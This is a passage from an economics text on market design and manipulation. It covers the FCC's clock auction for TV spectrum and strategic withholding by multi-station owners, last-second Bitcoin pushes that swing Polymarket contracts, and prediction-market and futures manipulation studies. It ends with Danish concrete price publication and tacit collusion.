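3. A station could leave whenever its price fell. It then received no payment, and the FCC had to find it a channel.
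4. Before lowering a station's price, the FCC used a program to check that the station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside all those that had left. If it could not, its price froze and the station became a provisional seller.
5. When no price could fall any further, phone companies bid for the cleared spectrum in 416 areas, with prices rising until demand matched supply.
6. If the phone companies' bids did not cover the payments to stations and certain other costs, the FCC chose a smaller target and the stations' prices began to fall again.

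The offers depended on a figure called broadcast volume, which is proportional to

√(people the station reaches × number of its interference constraints).

An interference constraint prevents two stations from using the same channel or neighbouring ones. Stations with high broadcast volumes got higher offers because they were usually worth more to their owners or harder to move to another channel. If two stations had the same number of constraints but one reached four times as many people, that station's offer was twice as high.

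The check in step 4 was difficult because it involved more than a million constraints, and the auction needed about 75,000 such checks. If the program could not find an answer in time, the FCC treated the station as impossible to fit. This meant the FCC might pay for a station unnecessarily, but it never promised a channel it could not provide.

The FCC ran four stages before the money was enough:

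| Spectrum to clear | Stations' total price | Phone companies' total offer |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Cutting the target by a third reduced the stations' total price by almost nine-tenths. The phone companies' total offer barely changed, so they were paying more per megahertz.

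### Why one station's owner should bid honestly

Suppose a station is worth $20 million to its owner and the current offer is $30 million. An owner who stays in the auction may sell for $30 million. If the price keeps falling, the owner can still leave at $20 million and be no worse off than if they had left at once. Once the offer drops below $20 million, an owner who stays can only sell at a loss or leave later with nothing gained. The best plan is to stay until the price falls below the station's value and then leave.

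The second-price auction that Google once used also rewards honest bidding, but the reason is harder to see. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2015) gives the example of a bidder who values an object at $10. In a sealed auction, a bid of $11 might win the object for much less than $10 if rivals bid low, while a bid of $10 might lose if a rival bids more. To see that $11 is never the better bid, the bidder has to compare both bids against each possible set of rival bids. In an open auction where the price rises, the bidder only has to check whether the current price is above $10.

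Li calls rules obviously strategy-proof if, at the first moment when a trader could depart from the honest plan, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying honest. The clock auction meets this stricter test, but the sealed second-price auction does not.

He tested the idea in the laboratory with three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair should lead to the same result, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. People chose the honest strategy significantly more often in that one, even after playing five times and seeing the results. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that people in real markets also fail to notice when honesty is best. Organisers can be wrong about it too. Google once advertised an auction format as one where honesty was the best strategy, when it was not.

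A station's owner did not have to trust the FCC either. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2019) points out that owners need to know only that the price can never rise and that they can leave whenever it falls. If the FCC had secretly ignored its freezing rule, it could have pushed the price lower, but honest bidding would still have been the owner's best plan.

### Why the designers chose a clock

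Milgrom and Segal advised the FCC on the design. The obvious alternative was a Vickrey auction, which generalises the second-price auction. It would have bought the set of stations with the lowest total value and paid each seller the highest price the seller could have asked and still sold. To calculate one price, the FCC would have had to find the best arrangement of about 2,000 stations twice and subtract one total value from the other. An error of 1 per cent in one total would have changed the price by 20 times the value of an average station.

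The clock has other advantages, even with three stations. Suppose they stand in a line and only one channel is left. The middle station interferes with both outer stations, which do not interfere with each other. The FCC must therefore buy either the middle station, worth $10 million, or both outer ones, worth $4 million each.

A Vickrey auction buys the outer two stations. Either could have asked for $6 million and still sold, so the FCC pays each of them $6 million, or $12 million in total. If the two owners secretly agreed to ask for only $1 million each, each would receive $9 million. Suppose the FCC instead uses a clock auction that offers the middle station twice as much as the others. The middle station leaves when its offer falls to $10 million and the others' offers fall to $5 million each. Neither outer station can now fit, so the FCC buys both for $10 million in total. In the clock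 auction, if each owner has only one station, no group of owners can all gain by bidding dishonestly.

The clock can also lead the FCC to buy the wrong stations. If the outer two are worth $6 million and $1 million, the FCC should buy both, which loses $7 million in value. But the $6 million station leaves the auction first, when the middle one's offer is $12 million. The middle station can then no longer fit, so the FCC buys it, which loses $10 million in value.

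Milgrom and Segal simulated auctions for 202 stations around New York, few enough to compute both the clock auction and the Vickrey auction. The stations bought in the clock auction were worth on average 5 per cent more than the cheapest possible set, but the FCC paid 24 per cent less than under the Vickrey rule. The Vickrey calculations took more than 90 days of computer time, compared with 1.5 hours for the clock auction. The clock auction also doesn't reveal the lowest price a winning station would have accepted, which saves the government some embarrassment over windfalls.

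All these results assume that each station has a separate owner, or at least that each owner treats its stations separately, but many owners had several stations.

### An owner with two stations

Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, studied what such owners could do. In an example based on theirs, three stations are worth $1 million, $3 million and $5 million. Only one can stay on air, and the FCC's opening offer to each is $9 million. One firm owns the two cheaper stations.

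If everyone bids honestly, the $5 million station leaves when the price falls to $5 million, and the FCC buys the other two at that price. If the firm instead refuses to sell its $3 million station, that station immediately takes the only channel, and the prices of the other two freeze at $9 million.

| | Honest bidding | Firm holds back its $3 million station |
|---|---|---|
| Station that stays on air | The $5 million one | The $3 million one |
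| FCC pays | $10 million | $18 million |
| Firm with two stations gains | $6 million | $8 million |
| Other owner gains | Nothing | $4 million |

The FCC buys two stations either way but pays 80 per cent more. Society also loses $2 million because the more valuable station goes off air.

The firm's calculation is easy to write down. Suppose an owner has k similar stations, each worth v, and would sell them all at a price p. If holding one back raises the price by d, the owner gives up p − v on that station and gains d on each of the others, so it profits when

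(k − 1) × d > p − v.

In the example, the firm gives up $2 million and gains $4 million. It can do this because it has market power, the ability of one trader to move the price by buying or selling less. An owner with one station gains nothing from a higher price for other people's stations, so it never profits by holding back. The FCC forbade stations to communicate with each other during the auction, which made it harder for separate owners to collude, but a firm that owns two stations can coordinate them without breaking that rule.

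### What the investors bought

Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms, LocusPoint, NRJ and OTA, bought 48 stations for about $380 million. Many of the stations were in financial trouble, and most were on the edges of big cities. Newspapers expected the firms to resell the stations to the FCC. The firms sold 19 stations in the auction and 26 more to other buyers soon afterwards.

| Firm | Stations bought | Sold in the auction | Profit on those | Sold soon afterwards | Loss on those |
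|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 | 2 | $9 million | 7 | $19 million |
| NRJ | 15 | 7 | $527 million | 7 | $4 million |
| OTA | 23 | 10 | $402 million | 12 | $2 million |

Doraszelski and colleagues think this pattern is hard to explain if the firms simply wanted to resell every station to the FCC. It fits a plan to hold some back, since the firms could lose a little on the unsold stations and gain much more on the others. But a firm that bid honestly on every station would also have been left with those the FCC did not need, so the pattern is weaker evidence of intent than it looks.

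American rules already limited how many stations one firm could own in an area, but they were meant to protect advertisers. They did not cover low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48.

The investors were only a small part of the problem. Of the 1,670 stations in the study, 1,368 belonged to owners with more than one station, mostly for reasons unrelated to the auction.

### How much holding back cost

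To estimate the effect, Doraszelski and colleagues first worked out each station's value to its owner from advertising revenue, industry accounts and past sale prices. They then simulated the auction with the FCC's own program, once with everyone bidding honestly and once with owners of more than one station in an area free to hold stations back. There are often several stable outcomes, so they found all of them and averaged the results.

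| Spectrum to clear | Payments with honest bidding | Payments with holding back | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

At the lower target, owners needed to hold back only about 29 of the 498 stations whose owners had another in the same area. Owners with a single station in an area did nothing unusual and still received 12.9 per cent more.

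In one simulated case from Philadelphia, holding back a station raised total payments in the area by far more than its owner gained. NRJ owned two stations there, worth $15.3 million and $0.2 million. By holding back the cheaper one, it gave up a profit of $40.6 million but earned $51.8 million more on the other. Its net gain was about $11 million, while total payments in the area rose by $539 million.

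The percentages are more believable than the dollar amounts. The model predicts payments of $2.8 billion at the final target, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. If holding back raised the real payments by 13.5 per cent, it added about $1.2 billion, but the model's total is too far off to establish that figure. Some of the estimated values for individual stations were also far off. The study valued a Los Angeles station at $3.3 billion, but the station left the auction at $205 million.

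Doraszelski and colleagues trace much of the gap to two assumptions, that every eligible station took part and that owners coordinated only within one area. When they used the actual list of participants, predicted payments rose to $4.8 billion, but the share due to holding back fell to 9.8 per cent. Letting NRJ also coordinate with a station in nearby Harrisburg raised payments in Philadelphia by another 6.3 per cent. In an earlier working paper, they had estimated the national rise in payments at between 7.0 and 20.7 per cent.

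Most of this money was a transfer from taxpayers to station owners. The FCC bought nearly the same stations in both simulations, so television lost little extra value. The higher prices seem unlikely to have forced the FCC to clear less spectrum, because at the 108 MHz target the stations' price was twice what the phone companies offered. Ausubel and colleagues, who helped design the auction, stress that the phone companies paid $19.3 billion after discounts for spectrum that its previous users gave up for about $10 billion. Holding back stations does not weaken that argument, since every seller accepted its price. But the comparison leaves out viewers who lost a channel.

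### A remedy and the designers' reply

An owner gains most by holding back a station with a low broadcast volume and selling one with a high volume, because the same fall in supply then raises a larger payment. Doraszelski and colleagues therefore propose requiring an owner who holds back a station to hold back all its stations with higher volumes too. Under this rule, NRJ would have had to give up the profit on its big station to keep its small Philadelphia station out. In the simulations, the rule cuts the rise in payments from 42.4 to 4.6 per cent at the higher target and from 13.5 to 3.9 per cent at the lower one. Doraszelski and colleagues do not address whether the FCC could legally have imposed it.

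Milgrom and Segal accept that market power was a potential problem. They say it became more important after the design was mostly finished, when investors began buying several stations in the same areas. They call its size an empirical question and wrote that the law kept the bids secret, but the FCC has since released them. The designers mainly wanted to attract hundreds of small broadcasters, most of whom would sell at most one station in an area and would not hire consultants. Known mechanisms that handle owners with several items give weaker guarantees as the number of items grows, so they might have performed badly with so many stations.

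The critics' figures partly support this priority. Going from full to actual participation raised predicted payments by almost 70 per cent, much more than holding back did. But the two are hard to separate, because an owner who keeps a station out to raise the price looks the same as one who does not want to sell. About 54 per cent of independent stations took part, compared with 40 per cent of those in chains. The FCC had welcomed investors because it expected them to be the keener sellers.

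### Large owners in small local markets

In the laboratory markets, each trader's influence shrank as more traders joined. More than a thousand stations took part in the FCC's auction, but a station in Philadelphia competed mainly with stations whose signals reached the same places. Stations in ten areas received three-quarters of the payments. An owner with a tiny share of the nation's stations could therefore have a large share of those competing in a particular area.

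Doraszelski and colleagues tested this by repeating the Philadelphia simulations with looser limits on interference, which made stations easier to substitute for one another. The average number of constraints on a station fell from 63 to 33. Payments also fell, and owners could raise them less by holding stations back. Under the loosest limit, though, a station that stayed on air could have lost up to 10 per cent of the population it served.

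## Bitcoin bets settled on a price that bettors could move

An owner of two television stations in the FCC's auction could gain by giving up a good sale on one to raise the price of the other. A trader with positions in two markets can do something similar. The best-documented recent case involves bets on the price of Bitcoin.

People place these bets in prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a candidate's victory costs 60 cents, buying it makes money on average only if the chance of victory is above 60 per cent, so people read the price as a probability. Two leading markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which records every trade on a public blockchain. Combined trading on the two rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026 (Dai,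 Jia and Yu, 2026, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*).

Most bettors cannot change who wins an election or a football match, but the fastest-growing contracts pay out according to the price of an asset, which anyone with enough money can move by trading it.

### The five-minute contract

On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A matching contract pays $1 if the price ends lower. A new pair opens every five minutes, day and night.

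The settlement price, which decides what a contract pays, comes from Chainlink, an outside service that combines prices from many exchanges. Until August 2026, Polymarket used one Chainlink reading at the start of the window and one at the end.

The settlement price combined prices from many exchanges, but a large enough purchase on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, could still move it, because traders who profit from price gaps keep prices on different exchanges close together. The Binance price was usually within about 0.025 per cent of Chainlink's combined price, and it implied the same winner about 85 per cent of the time.

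Binance is a much bigger market than Polymarket. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 of the contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But a manipulator needs to outweigh other traders only in the last few seconds, and Bitcoin's price typically changed by only 0.066 per cent over a whole window.

### How a push pays

A push works like this:

1. A trader buys "up" contracts on Polymarket.
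2. She waits until the last seconds of the window. If Bitcoin is already well above its starting price, she does nothing, because her bet will win anyway.
3. If Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price, she quickly buys enough of it on Binance to lift the price over the line.
4. She collects $1 for each contract and sells the Bitcoin, probably at a small loss because the rise does not last.

Suppose she holds 10,000 contracts. When the odds were close to even, the less likely side normally won 41 per cent of the time, but 65 per cent when a push backed it. If her push makes that much difference, her expected payout rises from $4,100 to $6,500, a gain of $2,400.

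She has to set this against the cost of the push. With N contracts, a chance of winning that rises from q₀ to q₁, and purchases of Bitcoin worth V on which she loses a share k, including fees, she profits if

N × (q₁ − q₀) > k × V.

If the bettor buys $1 million of Bitcoin to push up the price, she profits as long as she loses less than 0.24 per cent on buying and reselling it.

The contract's all-or-nothing payment makes this possible. Suppose Bitcoin costs $100,000 and the push raises its price by $20. Someone who owns one Bitcoin gains $20, but if the rise takes the price past the contract's threshold, 10,000 contracts that would have paid nothing pay $10,000 in total.

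### Traces in the Bitcoin market

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before any of Polymarket's short Bitcoin contracts existed with trading in the eight weeks after the launch. They divided each window into ten-second slices and measured the gap between Bitcoin purchases and sales in each slice. The gap in the final slice, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50 per cent larger after the launch than before.

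After the launch, about a tenth of the price change in the final ten seconds also reversed in the next ten, which had not happened before. If the late traders had been acting on news, the change should have lasted.

Both effects were strongest when moving the price was most likely to change which bets won. In about 6 per cent of windows, the "up" contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. In those windows, the final burst of trading was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the price change reversed.

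Dealers behaved as if they expected bettors to push the price. In the final seconds of the near-even windows, dealers on Binance offered about 19 per cent more Bitcoin close to the current price, since they have little to fear from a buyer who knows nothing about Bitcoin's value. Dealers on Polymarket cut their offers by about 64 per cent, since they risked selling a contract to someone who was about to make it win.

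### Overturned bets

To find the windows most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided the gap between purchases and sales in each window's final ten seconds by the gap's typical size earlier in that window. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which gave 1,613 windows with a final gap at least 16 times the typical one. The measure doesn't use the bet's price or result. More of the labelled windows fell at night and on weekends, when a purchase of the same size moves the price further.

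| Price of the favoured side ten seconds before the end | Underdog's win rate in ordinary windows | Underdog's win rate when a push backed it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

A push against a nearly certain winner overturned the result about one time in three. That alone does not prove intent, because a big late purchase raises Bitcoin's price whatever the buyer's reason. The label also covers a tenth of all windows, no matter how many people were cheating. About half of the pushes backed the side already ahead, even when that side had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning and a manipulator would gain almost nothing by helping it. Some of the 1,613 bursts were probably ordinary trading. The quick reversals and the concentration in near-even windows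 are better evidence of manipulation.

### Who gained

The blockchain shows the profit of every wallet, or trading account, on Polymarket. Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the labelled windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Out of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test. These are the profits before fees over the eight weeks:

| | Wallets | Labelled windows | Other windows |
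|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers (professional dealers) | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Dai and colleagues inferred who the manipulators were from their profits. The blockchain shows who held the bets, but not who bought Bitcoin on Binance at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that a trader could pass their test through luck or unrelated information. Picking out the winners also makes everyone else look worse, because the gains and losses in each window add up to zero. The $8.2 million is therefore what the most successful wallets earned in windows with large late trades, and nobody has traced it to particular attempts to move the price.

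Ordinary bettors can lose even when no manipulator is present. In Dai and colleagues' model, a Bitcoin dealer cannot tell whether a late buyer has information about Bitcoin's value or is trying to move the price, so the dealer raises the price less after any late purchase. An honest late purchase is then less likely to raise the price enough for a bet on "up" to win. In their worked example, someone who bets on "up" pays 50 cents for a contract that wins only 47 per cent of the time. The Bitcoin price also reflects Bitcoin's value less accurately, although buying Bitcoin becomes slightly cheaper.

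### Were the late trades hedges?

An innocent explanation is that dealers were protecting themselves against losses. A dealer who has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so the dealer might buy Bitcoin to offset the loss. This buying could unintentionally push the price above the level at which the contracts pay out.

Dai and colleagues doubt that hedging explains the pushes in Bitcoin's price, because the pushes overturned many bets that seemed nearly certain. When one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning with ten seconds left, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so a dealer has almost nothing to hedge.

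The timing does not fit hedging either. Dealers on Polymarket sold contracts steadily throughout the 300-second window, but the matching purchases of Bitcoin were close to zero after 215 seconds. About $1.7 million of purchases came in the final ten seconds. Hedging could still have made some pushes bigger, because a push that brings the price back towards the line gives dealers a new risk to cover.

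### Longer windows and averaged prices

Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract in October 2025 with the same settlement rule. When it settled, the extra late trading on Binance was only about 7 per cent, with no detectable effect on the size of price changes and no reversal.

In the model, a longer window helps because a push works only when earlier purchases and sales have nearly cancelled out. Suppose 30 per cent of traders know which way Bitcoin should go and the rest buy or sell at random. The chance that purchases and sales exactly cancel is 46 per cent after two trades, 15 per cent after ten and 7 per cent after twenty.

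The length of the window probably explains only part of the difference. If Bitcoin's price moves randomly, it typically ends up about 1.7 (√3) times as far from its starting price after fifteen minutes as after five. Near-ties should then be a little over half as common in the fifteen-minute contracts, but the extra trading in those contracts was only about a seventh as large. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract was introduced, when fewer people may have thought of pushing the price.

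Polymarket began settling the bets on an average price in August 2026, a few weeks after the press reported on the study. The average covered 30 seconds from 7 August and 60 seconds from 14 August. A push that lifts Bitcoin by $30 for the last ten seconds raises a 60-second average by $5. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule.

| | Before | After |
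|---|---|---|
| Extra late trading on Binance, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Underdog's win rate against a 90-cent favourite, with a push | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same without a push | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected wallets in windows with a push | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The fall in profits is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dai and colleagues chose the 921 wallets for their success before the change, and lucky traders would also have done worse afterwards. This selection does not affect the underdogs' win rates. Late trading also stopped concentrating in near-even windows, and Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had spread their pushes over the whole minute. Still, 6 per cent of windows after the change had a late burst large enough to count as a push, compared with 10 per cent before, which is another reason to think that many of the earlier bursts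 were harmless.

Other exchanges use prices that are harder to move. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average over the final 30 seconds or minute, and Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options use the price from its closing auction, which combines many people's orders. An exchange could also cap the number of contracts one person can hold, since the gain from pushing the price grows with that number. But a cap is hard to enforce where one person can open several wallets.

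### A stake outside the market

Traders manipulated settlement prices before cryptocurrency existed. In a futures contract, two people agree today on a price for goods at a later date. Some contracts require the seller to deliver the goods, so a buyer who has cornered the supply can force sellers to pay a high price for them. Under cash settlement, instead of delivering goods, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price on that date.

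Cash settlement removes the danger of a corner, but it lets traders profit by moving the price that settles their futures. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed that even people with no information about the goods can do this by taking a futures position and then trading the goods. For example, a trader who has bought futures on 1,000 tonnes of wheat gains $2,000 by raising the price $2 a tonne. If that takes buying 300 tonnes of wheat, and the trader later loses $2 on each, the manipulation costs $600 and leaves a profit of $1,400.

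The manipulator's futures position pays for the loss on wheat, just as the Polymarket contracts pay for the loss on Bitcoin. A trader who looked only at the wheat market would think the purchase foolish. Tirole's argument that nobody trades at an expected loss doesn't apply here, because it assumes that traders have no stake elsewhere.

Kumar and Seppi found that as more manipulators compete, their profits fall to zero, but they still affect how easily other people can trade. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, studied traders who use derivative contracts to protect themselves against risk and also trade the goods that set the settlement price. Their attempts to move that price can leave all of these traders worse off.

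### When a manipulator makes prices better

Other economists have argued that manipulators can improve a prediction market. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who will lose money to move the price towards a target, perhaps to make a policy look promising. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for the average bias they expect, so that bias has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average.

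A manipulator behaves like the noise traders whose mistakes make it worthwhile for others to gather information. Suppose an election contract is worth 60 cents and a manipulator pushes it to 70. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 70 and expect to gain 10 cents. The more often such errors appear, the more people will spend to learn the true chance. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson warns against confusing the effect of one purchase when nobody else changes what they do with the effect of a market in which people expect manipulators.

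Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in the laboratory in 2006. Other traders expected the manipulators' biased offers and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues then asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its market price, and gave some traders a stake in those forecasts. These traders tried to move the price, but there was no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate. Other experimenters, however, have found that manipulators with plenty of money and no other goal can ruin a market's forecasts.

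In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator can move the price of a contract but not its true value, so a well-informed trader who sells at 70 cents gains on average. On Polymarket, by contrast, a manipulator can change which side of the Bitcoin contract wins by moving the price of Bitcoin. A trader who correctly judges that Bitcoin is overpriced in the last second can profit by selling Bitcoin, but a bet on "down" still loses because the price corrects seconds later, after the contract's outcome is fixed.

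### A dealer that follows a formula

Hanson and Oprea's argument also requires that traders find it worthwhile to correct a wrong price, which depends partly on how the market sets prices. Polymarket matches people's bids and asks, much as in a double auction. Manifold, a website with thousands of small prediction markets, uses a program that is always ready to trade, so bettors do not have to wait for another person.

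The program holds a reserve of y "yes" shares, which pay 1 if the event happens, and n "no" shares, which pay 1 if it doesn't. The price of a yes share is n/(n + y). With 100 of each, the price is 50 per cent. Suppose a trader spends 10 on yes shares:

1. The program turns the 10 into 10 yes shares and 10 no shares, since one of each together always pays 1. It now holds 110 of both.
2. It gives the trader enough yes shares to bring y × n back to 100 × 100 = 10,000. It must keep 10,000/110, or 90.9, so the trader gets 19.1.
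3. The new price is 110/(110 + 90.9), or about 54.8 per cent.

This is the constant-product rule. Manifold uses a more general version that works the same way for markets that start at 50 per cent.

If the true chance is still 50 per cent, the trader's 19.1 shares are worth 9.55 on average, so the push cost 0.45. Someone else can restore the old price by spending 9.09 on "no" shares and can expect to gain the same 0.45. But this person is equally likely to win 10 or lose 9.09, so a cautious trader would reverse only part of the push. With reserves ten times as large, the same change in price would cost ten times as much.

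### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well traders correct such pushes. They chose 817 markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024, covering subjects such as elections, wars, sport and artificial intelligence. In each market, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or did nothing. Users bet with a play currency that they could convert into charity donations at 100 units to the dollar. No push cost more than about $2.

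| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0 |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi chose the direction of each push at random, so the events themselves can't explain the gap. Traders corrected part of each push, mostly in the first week, but more than half of the effect remained two months later.

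In their model, a push to the price can last for two reasons. Some traders may take the new price as evidence and change their own beliefs, and those who don't may lack the money or the willingness to take risks needed to undo the push. In a simulation with eleven traders whose beliefs were spaced evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and who did not learn from the price, a push from 50 to 55 per cent was only about 40 per cent undone once prices settled.

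After a week, traders had undone 47 per cent of the push in markets whose question was also on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and 23 per cent in the others. They had undone 33 per cent in markets with more traders and 17 per cent in those with fewer. In markets with trading in the previous day they had undone 51 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the rest. Only this last difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

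Play money does not seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency worth about a dollar a unit. They pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and a clear gap remained six days later. Among markets with recent trading, the share of the push that was undone was similar to the share in the first experiment.

Rasooly and Rozzi contrast this with an experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed random bets on racehorses and then cancelled them. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes, perhaps because racing bettors broadly agree on what the odds should be.

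The Manifold results do not refute Hanson and Oprea, because hardly anyone will research an election to earn a few cents by correcting a $2 push. They do show that small markets cannot rely on traders to do that research. Larger markets have more traders, but it is unclear whether they would do better. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that an expensive push might last longer, since it would cost more to undo and other traders might think it was better informed.

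### Bettors who can decide the event

Some bettors can change the event itself instead of moving a price. In April 2026 Kalshi suspended three candidates for Congress for five years each, according to ABC News' *Prediction market Kalshi suspends 3 congressional candidates* (2026). Ezekiel Enriquez and Matt Klein had bet on their own races and paid penalties of $784.20 and $539.85. Mark Moran, a Senate candidate in Virginia, had bet on himself in a market on who would run for office that year, and then announced that he was running. Kalshi fined him $6,229.30 and ordered him to give up any profits. Moran said he had bet on his own race because he wanted to get caught.

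A bet on their own victory barely changes a candidate's behaviour, because the candidate already wants to win. A bet on their own defeat would be more worrying. But one person alone decides whether to run. If that person holds 10,000 contracts on the decision, bought at 20 cents each, they can gain $8,000 just by making the choice that pays $1 per contract.

More cases followed in August. Roll Call's *North Carolina candidate in battleground race penalized for betting on her campaign* (2026) reports that Kalshi fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for the House, $25,000 and suspended her for three years. She called the bet "a dumb mistake". AP's *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading* (2026) reports that Kalshi also fined Santos more than $71,000, alleging that he had bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address.

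Averaging the settlement price does not protect a market from people who control the outcome, so exchanges have to restrict who may trade. In March 2026, Kalshi banned candidates from betting on their own campaigns. Campaign staff are harder to deal with because they may know about private polls, which gives them an advantage even without power over the result. Some have made thousands of dollars this way.

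Someone who pushes the price in an election market could also change the election's result, and traders who bet on the original odds would then lose. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR in *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) that election markets can be self-fulfilling, because a candidate may do worse if people think the campaign is failing.

Polymarket investigated dozens of bets on the November 2026 elections and referred at least two cases to its federal regulator. Users of its international site can trade without giving their names, although its head of investigations says her team has always been able to identify possible suspects. Kalshi said in July that it had blocked dozens of campaign staff from election markets, but at least one of them told NPR they had got around the block.

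## Danish concrete and the effect of publishing prices

Publishers who sold advertising through Google complained that they could see too little of how its exchange worked, but markets don't always work better when everyone can see more. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority, the Competition Council, tried to improve the market for ready-mixed concrete by publishing prices, and prices went up.

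Danish concrete firms seldom changed their public list prices, but they gave individual customers confidential discounts that averaged between a quarter and a third of the list price. The Council thought this secrecy weakened competition. In October 1993 it decided to collect and publish firms' invoice prices, hoping that builders would use the figures to find bargains.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied what happened next. The Council covered two standard grades of concrete at 18 production sites, with seven around Copenhagen, six around Aarhus and five in Northern Jutland. For one month in each quarter, it reported each site's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices, usually about three months afterwards. Between January and October 1994, the average reported price rose by 19 per cent, while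 consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. The average reported price then stayed roughly level.

The change was sharpest around Aarhus, where four plants with three owners supplied nearly the whole market. Early in 1994 their prices varied by up to 30 per cent around the average. The Council released its first figures on 8 April. Between April and July prices jumped by 20 to 25 per cent, and by late 1995 they were within 2 to 4 per cent of the average. The lowest prices rose towards the average, so the firms had stopped giving their biggest discounts.

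### Other explanations for the rise

A shortage of capacity does not explain the price rise. Concrete production was almost 20 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1993, as building recovered from a recession. But in 1987 the industry had produced over 50 per cent more than in 1994 while using only about 41 per cent of its production capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity. Costs do not explain the rise either, because wages and energy prices hardly moved and cement became cheaper.

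Prices rose much less around Copenhagen and in Northern Jutland than around Aarhus, which also fits the idea that publication caused the increases. A lorry can carry wet concrete for only about two hours, so typically fewer than five plants can serve a given building site. Around Copenhagen the Council's figures covered only half of the plants, so firms could not observe many of their rivals' prices. In Northern Jutland the plants were so far apart that some may have had no nearby rival to watch.

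The study has a serious gap because the Council refused to give the researchers its data from before January 1994. They also had no region where prices went unpublished to use as a comparison, so they could not show what prices would have been without publication. The Council stopped publishing prices in December 1996, after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

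### When undercutting a rival does not pay

Suppose, using invented figures, that two firms can each make concrete for 400 kroner a cubic metre, and local builders buy 100 cubic metres a month from whichever is cheaper. If the firms compete, the price falls to 400 and neither makes a profit. If both charge 500, they split the orders and each makes a profit of 5,000 kroner a month. A firm that charges 499 instead gets all the orders and makes 9,900 that month, but its rival then cuts its price to 400 for good, and neither makes a profit again.

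Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. A firm that keeps its price high expects

5,000 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 5,000/(1 − δ).

Keeping the price up is worth at least as much as the 10,000 from undercutting if δ is 1/2 or more. With a δ of 0.9, it is worth 50,000, so the firm keeps its price up. A firm with a δ of 0.4 undercuts, because keeping its price up is worth only 8,333.

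The firms never have to meet or make an agreement, so economists call this tacit collusion. The prospect of future profit enforces it, just as it enforced the two farmers' promise to share their harvests. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, show how the condition changes with the number of sellers and the speed of their reactions. With n equal sellers, each gives up only 1/n of the profit by undercutting but captures all of it. If the others take T months to react, the undercutter enjoys the whole profit for T months. Together these give

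δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With a δ of 0.9 a month, the high price survives only if rivals react within these times:

| Equal sellers | Longest delay that still supports the high price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
| 3 | 3 months |
| 4 | 2 months |

### Why secret discounts break collusion

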